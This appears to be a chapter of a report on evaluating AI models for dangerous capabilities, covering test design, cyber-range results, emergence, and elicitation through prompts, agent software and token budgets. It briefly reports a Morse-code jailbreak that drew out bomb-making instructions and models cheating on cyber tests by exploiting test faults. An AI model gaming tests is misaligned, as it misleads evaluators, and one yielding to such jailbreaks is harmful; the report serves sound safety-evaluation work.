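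A sensible tester therefore runs the cheap tests on every model and uses the expensive ones to find out what scores on the cheap tests mean. If a new model does consistently worse on relevant tests than an older one that proved safe, testers can usually stop there. If it does much better than any previous model, the cheap tests can only indicate possible danger, since nobody yet knows what such a high score means.

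### A trial that took longer than the diffusion lag

The largest human trial so far shows why direct tests are useful but give poor warning of new capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safeguards switched off.

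The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it, though this too could be chance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

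The trial shows a large gap between answering questions and helping beginners. Models of that period outperformed experts on some written biology tests, yet they often gave the participants wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A tester who had looked only at the written tests would probably have overestimated the danger. But the trial does not show that the models were useless. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

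The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session on 22 August 2025 and nearly eight months after the first on 26 June. Most estimates of the diffusion lag are shorter than that. By November 2025, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, in general ability, though not necessarily in biology. The organisers must have known their results before publishing them, but if the trial had found a large effect, anyone relying on the paper would have learned of it about three months after a model of similar general ability became available for download.

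Faster analysis would help, but recruitment and the eight weeks participants spend in the laboratory can't be shortened much. Developers can gain more time by running such trials on unreleased models, or by using each trial to learn which quick tests predict its result.

### How tests fall behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled mathematically how the choice of tests affects the monitoring lag, the delay before tests reveal a capability. They place all dangers on a single scale. An AI system's true level of danger, *y*ₜ, rises over time and can't be observed directly. Tests at each level *y* have a sensitivity *r*(*y*), the rate at which they detect a system that has reached that level. The model assumes no false alarms, so tests for levels above the true one always come back negative. The testers' estimate is the highest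 level at which any test comes back positive.

The chance that they have still not noticed a system crossing the threshold *y*\* is then

$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level matter, because passing easier tests doesn't show that the system has crossed the threshold, and the system can't yet pass harder ones. If the sensitivity has the same value *k* at every level, the formula becomes exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). The testers then underestimate the system by about 1/*k* levels on average, so halving the sensitivity doubles the average error.

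In their examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is normally at 5, and AI systems rise one level per time step. With a sensitivity of 2, testers notice that a system has crossed the threshold after half a step on average. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they take about 1.5 steps, if they notice at all. The next table gives the chance that a system reaches level 10 without the tests ever revealing that it crossed the threshold.

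| Coverage | Sensitivity of 2 | Sensitivity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at all levels | Almost 0% | 8% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| Same drop, with the threshold well above level 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

If a step took two months, a lag of 1.5 steps would be three months, most of the four-month lead that a defender against cyberattacks can reasonably plan on. The underestimate also makes progress appear to have slowed, because the testers' estimate stops rising where testing becomes sparse, even though the systems keep improving.

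Bova and colleagues tried concentrating tests near the threshold by swapping the two sensitivities, so that there was hardly any testing up to level 6 and good testing above it. Testers noticed the crossing about one step later than with even coverage. They also saw almost no rise beforehand, so they had little reason to prepare or to pay for more tests. The opposite policy is to test only just beyond what current systems can do. Testers then choose the next tests from their last estimate, which was already too low, so the errors accumulate, and a sudden jump can carry a system past all of their tests.

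Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. For the attack on hospitals, testers whose best model can barely find planted flaws should spend some of their money on isolated target machines and some on building a cyber range, even if every model would fail on it today. They also find that testers who start late do worse, because they have to build more tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger is rising.

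The percentages are not forecasts. Bova and colleagues chose the sensitivities for illustration, and they explain that nobody can yet derive such rates from real test results. Real tests also produce false alarms, and real abilities don't lie on one scale, as GLM-5.2 showed when it lagged by very different amounts on different tests. But the argument for spreading the tests depends only on the weaker assumption that testers are unsure how far ahead the next model will be.

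### Abilities that nobody listed

If an ability is missing from the list, no way of splitting the budget will help detect it. Testing has zero sensitivity to that ability, so by the formula above the chance of missing it is 100%.

Some gaps in what developers look for are deliberate. OpenAI tracks only capabilities it can measure, so it puts others, such as deliberately underperforming on tests, into a separate group for further research. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025 and handles it through rules on how people may use its products. Other gaps come from how people imagine a danger.

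Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview went from finding programmers' mistakes in encryption software to finding mathematical flaws in the encryption methods themselves. The model significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers, on lattice cryptography, with results from unreleased models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption that protects the internet*. None of these findings threatens a system in use today, so a cyber test that counts working break-ins would have scored them zero. Anthropic may well have been looking for this ability, but a developer that tested only for break-ins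 would have missed it.

The available remedies are partial, and each finds different things. In open-ended exploration, testers give a model varied problems and plenty of freedom, and look for anything surprising. This can reveal abilities that nobody had thought of, but it produces no score to compare with the next model's, and finding nothing proves little. Expert red teams, specialists who try to misuse the model, can recognise a significant result that a general tester would overlook. For example, a cryptographer would understand why a slightly faster attack on a simplified cipher matters. However, experts mostly look within their own field, and there are too few of them to examine every model.

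Broad collections of tasks are cheaper to run repeatedly. If one task in a thousand would reveal an ability, a random collection of 1,000 tasks has about a 63% chance of including at least one such task, and a collection of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Real collections do worse because people choose tasks that they find interesting and can grade automatically, so different collections tend to miss the same abilities. The Forum also recommends general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which can detect a jump that specialised tests miss, though they don't show what the model can now do. Many developers therefore set in advance an improvement in scores, or a length of time, that triggers a thorough examination of a model even if it seems far from every threshold.

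Once exploration reveals a new ability, testers can add it to the list and look for its precursors. These are fairly easy to find in cryptography. A cipher such as AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers practise on versions with fewer rounds, as Anthropic's researchers did. Testers can track a model's progress by the number of rounds it can break, long before it threatens the full cipher.

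## Building tests that show partial progress

Testers get an earlier warning if they can tell a model that almost succeeds at a dangerous task from one that gets nowhere. For example, a model that breaks six rounds of a cipher when its predecessor broke five has improved, even though it can't break the full cipher. Few dangerous tasks have a built-in scale like this. An attack on a network either gains full control or it doesn't, and if a test records only that outcome, some of the time to prepare is gone by the time a model succeeds.

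### Sudden jumps and how testers score them

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how sudden new abilities are. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and the trend in the smaller models' scores doesn't predict it. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version clearly had some ability.

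Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type trained with much more computation, later beat chance. Testers who accepted the developers' explanation would have stopped watching for the ability too early.

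In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in test scores came from how researchers scored the answers. Under exact-match scoring, an answer with one wrong digit gets zero, the same as gibberish. Suppose the answer to a sum has four digits and a model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 6% to 24% to 66%. Meanwhile, the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2 to 1.2 to 0.4.

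*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, as an example of a measure on which improvement tends to look smooth. *Emergence* (2025) quotes the abstract by Schaeffer and colleagues, which states that alleged emergent abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics". Statistics matter because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time will often score zero on a test with 100 questions.

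Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of the tasks with jumps, they found that models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get every detail of a long answer right.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. They compared the models by their loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size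 performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained on the two exam tests when Du and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct choice.

Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the experiment shows improvement that started late more than a sudden jump. Partial credit on those exams would still have given no early warning, because it would have shown no progress before the threshold. The loss would have given some warning, but only to someone who already knew the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies to one collection of text and one model design.

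*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the way tests are scored explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. Nobody can yet tell in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. Testers should prefer continuous scores because they remove one cause of surprise, but a flat score doesn't prove that an ability is far away.

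Even a jump that comes purely from a pass mark can matter a great deal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which an underlying score *z* rises smoothly with the model's scale *s*, and the model succeeds (*A* = 1) only above a threshold *τ*:

$$z_s = a \log s + b, \qquad A_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_s > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A hospital under attack keeps its network while the attacker's model falls just short, but may lose it when a slightly better model comes out. The harm is sudden even though the model improved gradually. Early warning therefore requires a way to measure how close models are to succeeding.

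### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

An attack on a network has many more parts to get right than a four-digit sum. Suppose it takes 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the first failure ends the attempt. Then

$$P(\text{full success}) = p^{32}, \qquad \text{mean steps completed} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

| Success per step | Mean steps before the first failure | Full success | At least one full success in ten attempts |
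|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19.4% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52.4% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72.5% | Almost 100% |

If a model's success rate per step improves from 80% to 90%, a tester who makes ten attempts with each version and counts only full successes will probably see none from either, even though the mean number of steps completed more than doubles. A further eight-point improvement, to 98%, takes the model from hardly ever completing the attack to completing it more often than not. An attacker who is willing to keep trying benefits much earlier, as the last column shows. At 95% per step, the model still fails four times out of five, but it will probably succeed at least once in ten attempts.

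Real steps are not equally hard, and one difficult step can make the average number of steps completed a poor guide to how close a model is to success. Suppose that a model succeeds at 31 of an attack's 32 steps 99% of the time, and at the remaining one only 10% of the time. It completes the attack in about 7% of attempts, wherever the hard step comes. But if the hard step is number 12, the model completes 12 steps on average, and if it is number 30, the average is 25. In either case, the model would complete the attack about 72% of the time if it became as reliable at the hard step as at the others. That jump from 7% to 72% would be a genuine improvement, and the average number of steps would not predict it.

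Models can also try again after a failure. With three independent tries at each step, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on a single try would get through the step 99.2% of the time, and its chance of completing all 32 steps would rise from 0.08% to 77%. This is one reason a larger token budget can change a result so much. In practice the tries are not independent, since a model that has misunderstood the network may make the same mistake three times, and a clumsy attempt may lock the account it needs. In long attempts the steps also depend on one another, because a model that loses track of what it has already done becomes more likely to fail at everything that follows.

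### What AISI's ranges showed in 2026

AISI originally adapted hacking challenges from public competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems, and barely represented the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is the simulated network attack on which GLM-5.2 lagged by almost seven months. It has about 20 machines in four sections of a company network, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

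The table gives the number of full completions on this range and two others, with a 90% confidence interval for the true success rate.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Full completions | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–26% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9–61% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9–61% |
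| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 30–85% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 9–61% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 76–100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 78–100% |

Before April, no model had fully completed The Last Ones, so a chart of full completions would have shown no progress. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, the most of any model before Mythos Preview, which averaged 22. Step counts would therefore have shown in advance that models were already getting halfway through the attack.

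If all steps were equally hard and independent, an average of 16 steps would correspond to about 95% success per step and a 22% chance of completing the attack. Opus 4.6 would then be expected to complete about two of its ten attempts, but it completed none. An average of 22 corresponds to a 46% chance, and Mythos Preview completed three attempts when four or five would have been typical. Both shortfalls are small enough to be due to chance, but they would also be expected if some of the later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

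The intervals in the table are wide because ten attempts are very few. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is the success rate at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 26\%$$

Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence of safety because they don't rule out a true success rate of 20%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

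The same caution applies to improvements. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least the observed margin, six completions to three, nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version never completed, which is further evidence that the improvement was real. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that such gains don't always need a new release, so testers who examine a model only once can miss them.

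After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges, of which Zero Energy is the hardest. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers deliberately left no route in for the model to find. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The network's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches for attacks on each machine. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would gain that control.

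On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had completed its newest range in every run that was not cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, which suggests that it was less far behind than its zero success rate implies.

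A test with several levels of difficulty measures the same two generations better. Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, which has models attack real software and hardware, and reports the success rates in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

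Here the older model clearly has some of the ability, the newer one scores 2 to 4.5 times as high, and the test leaves room for the next model to improve. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

The two models that passed Zero Energy still differ in the time and money they needed. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A test that records time and cost can show progress even after every model passes.

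### Running out of hard tasks

A test reaches its ceiling when the best models solve nearly everything in it, and it can no longer measure how much better the next model is. AISI's collection of short cyber tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, despite a cap on their token budgets. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. Keeping the cap makes scores comparable over the years but understates what the models can do.

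The Last Ones went unsolved for only slightly longer. No model completed it before April, but by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 routinely came close to completing it, according to a chart described by The Decoder. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI now warns that models may overtake new ranges before they are finished.

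Sorting tasks by difficulty helps, because models start to succeed at one level before they have solved every task at the level below. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* shows this pattern in AISI's cyber tasks. Success at apprentice level rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was solving 73% of the expert tasks, so that level also had less room left to show progress.

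### Memorised answers and faulty tasks

A score can also be high because the model has seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the test's questions or answers were in the training data. So it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used far less text, so the improvement was real, though the perfect score may have exaggerated Astra's skill. Astra also found and used two unreported flaws in V8.

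Test scores can mislead when tasks are broken or when models have seen them in training. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real bugs in open-source programs, had both problems, even though human developers had checked its 500 tasks before OpenAI published it in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 of the full 500) had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. A model that had never seen the test might therefore do everything right and score only about 84%, and a score well above that could be a sign of memorisation.

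A broken task can also make a model look weaker or stronger at the tested skill than it is. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result didn't measure its ability to attack industrial equipment. In Zero Energy, a badly configured router made the models look stronger by letting them pretend to be inside the network from the start, so they didn't have to break in. The two successes therefore show what a model can do after an initial breach, but AISI still doesn't know how often the models would have managed that breach themselves.

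Models sometimes exploit faults in tests on purpose. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If a model finds the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove, passing doesn't show that it has the skill the test was meant to measure, though it may well show another skill.

### Rules for designing a test

These rules would have prevented or softened most of the failures above. The examples use the simulated attack on hospitals.

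1. Give credit for the positions an attacker has to reach, such as control of an administrator's account or access to patient records, and accept any route to them. Fix the list before the first run. This works even for a network with no planned route, where testers have no list of steps to count.

2. Start some runs partway through. If a model always stalls before it reaches the hospital's servers, testers can give it the access it failed to gain and see what it does next. This reveals whether one missing skill is hiding several others. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

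3. Choose tasks over a wide range of difficulty, so that the best current model solves about half of them. Set the difficulty by how models actually perform, since human estimates can be misleading.

4. Decide how many runs to make from the smallest success rate that would be worrying. To show with 95% confidence that a model completes the attack less than 5% of the time, testers need 59 failures and no successes. At the $85 that AISI paid for a long run with Opus 4.6, this would cost about $5,000. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that saves money by continuing only the tests whose results are still uncertain.

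5. Report the cost of a success with the failures included. A model that costs $46 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs an attacker $460 per success, which may be trivial compared with a ransom.

6. Keep some of the tasks private, and replace any that may have leaked. After each change, run a few older models again, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score means a weaker model or a harder test.

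7. Read the records of what the model did, for successes as well as failures. A success may turn out to be a shortcut or a remembered answer, and a failure may turn out to be a crashed server.

8. Start building the replacement before any model completes the current test. The Last Ones went from its first completion to near its ceiling in a few months, and a range like Zero Energy takes five months to build, so testers who wait for the first success will probably be left without a useful test.

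## Getting a model to show the most it can do

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. When elicitation is weak, a model can score low even on a well-built test of something it can do, so testers can't tell from a low score whether the model lacks the ability.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, showed how much a model's score can depend on the software that runs it. They ran two open-weight models on ExploitBench with software that ends a run when the model stops acting. More than nine in ten runs ended that way, mostly because the model gave up or declared itself finished with budget left. When other software kept Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro working for up to 2,000 turns, its score on 21 of the tasks rose from 32.4% to 67.0%, with no change to the model. GPT-5.5 had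 scored 58.6% on the same tasks, but with only 300 turns, so MiMo is not necessarily the better model. A tester who used the ordinary software would have placed MiMo far behind GPT-5.5, even though a patient attacker could get a score similar to GPT-5.5's out of it.

Testers have weeks to find ways to get more out of a model, while everyone else can keep looking for as long as it stays in use. So testers need to know what the model can do today and roughly how much more others will get it to do later.

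### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts many such improvements on one scale. If a technique lets a model trained with *C* operations reach a score that would otherwise take *C*′ operations of training, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is *C*′/*C*.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per use, compared with before |
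|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Training the model to use a web browser | Over 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Agent software that searches and learns from mistakes | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and having a trained checker pick one | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
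| Further training on cleaned-up scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing the training compute more than fivefold would, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original. Davidson and colleagues based these estimates on results from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models. OpenAI's o1, for example, reasons step by step without being asked, so asking for this in a prompt probably helps much less now.

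Prompts are still the easiest thing to vary, and an unlucky wording can hide much of what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. The system had the knowledge, but its safeguards had hidden it. A refusal and a failure both score zero, so testers should switch off the safeguards where they can and otherwise count refusals separately.

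Agent software costs more to build. It passes a model's commands to tools, returns the results and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared entries on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. On that test, the software mattered nearly as much as the model. The best and worst agent software were 19.4 percentage points apart when used with the same model, while the best and worst Claude models were 22.8 points apart when used with the same software.

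More elaborate software does not always help. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, it mainly helped weaker models on bug repair, while only the stronger models could make good use of it on open-ended work, such as writing a whole program. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that adding planners and teams of agents to a plain coding agent often made strong models worse at machine-learning work. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes tuned software that raised the average score but left the agent less able to solve the harder problems, which are the ones that matter for early warning. Testers should therefore try at least one plain agent and one built for the task, and look at results on the hard tasks separately.

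Letting a model make repeated attempts requires no new software, only more computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AISI experiment in which models could submit any number of answers. Compared with the first answer alone, success rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On the exam, models gained 25.2 points if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and 9.3 points if they weren't. Such feedback is realistic for cyberattacks, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. It would overstate a model's ability on questions whose answers its users can't check.

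Testers can spend a fixed budget on one long run or several short ones. Splitting it into ten runs raised the share of exam questions that models solved at least once from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the gain was under three percentage points, and three of the newest models did worse. Long attacks are probably more like FrontierMath, since a short run may end before the model makes progress. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that continuing a run works better up to a certain budget, and starting afresh works better beyond it. Testers should be able to estimate that budget from a few trial tasks.

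### Larger token budgets

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, usually a short word or part of a longer one. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

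The safety research firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure the effect on GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares Lyptus's result with two from AISI.

| Model | Success rate used | Time horizon at the smaller budget | Time horizon at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus Research) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |
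| A recent frontier model (AISI) | 80% | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
| The frontier in mid-2026 (AISI) | 80% | About 2 hours at 2.5 million | About 14 hours at 50 million |

At these rates, doubling the budget makes the time horizon 1.5 to 1.7 times as long. The Lyptus figure may be a little high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary, says that the firm reran only the tasks the model had failed. If so, part of the gain came from a second try. Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a small budget also hides some of the progress from one model to the next. AISI found that its trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

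Success rates, unlike time horizons, tend to rise by a fixed amount each time the budget doubles. If a model succeeds at a share *S*₀ of tasks with budget *B*₀, then

$$S(B) = S_0 + k \log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

Testing with too few tokens can understate a model's ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would measure about 17%. In AISI's real tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the larger budget cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Most of the expense comes from having many tasks and repeating each one.

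Performance on AISI's cyber ranges follows the same logarithmic pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models up to February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. AISI observed no plateau. In later tests with newer models, however, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens on one range, The Last Ones. The two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have lacked the skills to go further, and Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps.

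Outside such tasks, a larger budget may help very little. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not reliably score higher on a test of defensive security work. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. That would make attack skills especially easy to underestimate.

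Giving a model much more computing per task can partly make up for weaker training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much computing per task to do equally well. It also finds that every generation of models eventually reaches a plateau, so extra computing per task can make up for only a limited gap in training.

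### Further training

Further training is usually the most expensive way to bring out a model's full abilities, and testers often skip it. They need the developer's help to train a closed model, but anyone with enough hardware can train an open-weight one. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 through further training alone, so a test of GLM-5.2 would soon have been out of date.

Training and agent software can also reinforce each other. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with software that gave it plenty of information beat a 7-billion-parameter model with less informative software by 14.1 points. Models did better when they had the more informative software during training than when they received it only afterwards. An attacker who can both train a model and improve its software may therefore get more from it than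 testing each change separately would suggest.

Further training helps a tester mainly by making a model's failure to show an ability more convincing. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) points out that a dangerous ability is probably further away if it doesn't appear even after training aimed at it than if it only fails to appear in response to prompts.

### Setting a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered dangerous. To set the buffer's size, testers need to estimate how much others will improve on their elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to take account of the resources available to attackers, but notes that the developer could say more about what it assumes those resources are. Without such assumptions, nobody can check whether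 the buffer is large enough.

Suppose a developer has decided to act when a model can complete attack tasks that take an expert 12 hours, with 80% success. It makes these assumptions:

- The period to cover is seven months, the long end of the diffusion lag for cyber skills. A defender planning repairs should assume four months, but here the longer period is the cautious choice because it leaves others more time to improve their methods.
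- Testers use 10 million tokens per attempt. By the end of the period, falling prices will lead attackers to use 40 million.
- The time horizon grows with the budget to the power of 0.65, the rate at which AISI's frontier estimate goes from 2 hours to 14.
- Better agent software will multiply the time horizon by 1.5, and further training by 1.6. Both figures are guesses, which the developer should replace with its own measurements.

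The total expected gain is

$$M = \left(\frac{40}{10}\right)^{0.65} \times 1.5 \times 1.6 \approx 2.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.6 \approx 6$$

The developer should therefore act when its own tests show a time horizon of 12/6 = 2 hours.

With a margin this large, the developer may restrict a useful model long before it is dangerous. If time horizons double every four months, models reach 2 hours about ten months before they reach 12. Testers can shrink the margin to 2.4 by using 40 million tokens themselves, which removes the first factor and costs a few thousand dollars in extra computing. The developer can then wait until its tests show 5 hours, which is only about five months early.

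The three gains may also overlap, since better software and further training could fix the same mistakes. If so, multiplying them overstates the margin. One way to handle the uncertainty is to start more thorough testing at 2 hours and impose the full restrictions somewhere between 2 and 5 hours.

If a test's token budget is far too small, adding a margin can't make up for it, and the only remedy is to test with more tokens. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 20% success rate with 50 million tokens. AISI's hypothetical model gains 25 percentage points between 2 million and 50 million tokens, so the lowered threshold at 2 million would be minus 5%. Even a model that failed every task would exceed it.

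### When to stop

People can act on a positive result without further elicitation. If a model breaks into the test network on a small budget, more effort can only show that it is more capable. Testers should report successes immediately and save the long, expensive work for models that seem safe. Outside testers, who often have little time with a model, may have to say that they stopped early.

For a negative result, the most useful evidence is a curve of the score against the budget. Testers can get the whole curve from one set of long runs, by counting which of them had succeeded by each smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, judging by the last doubling:

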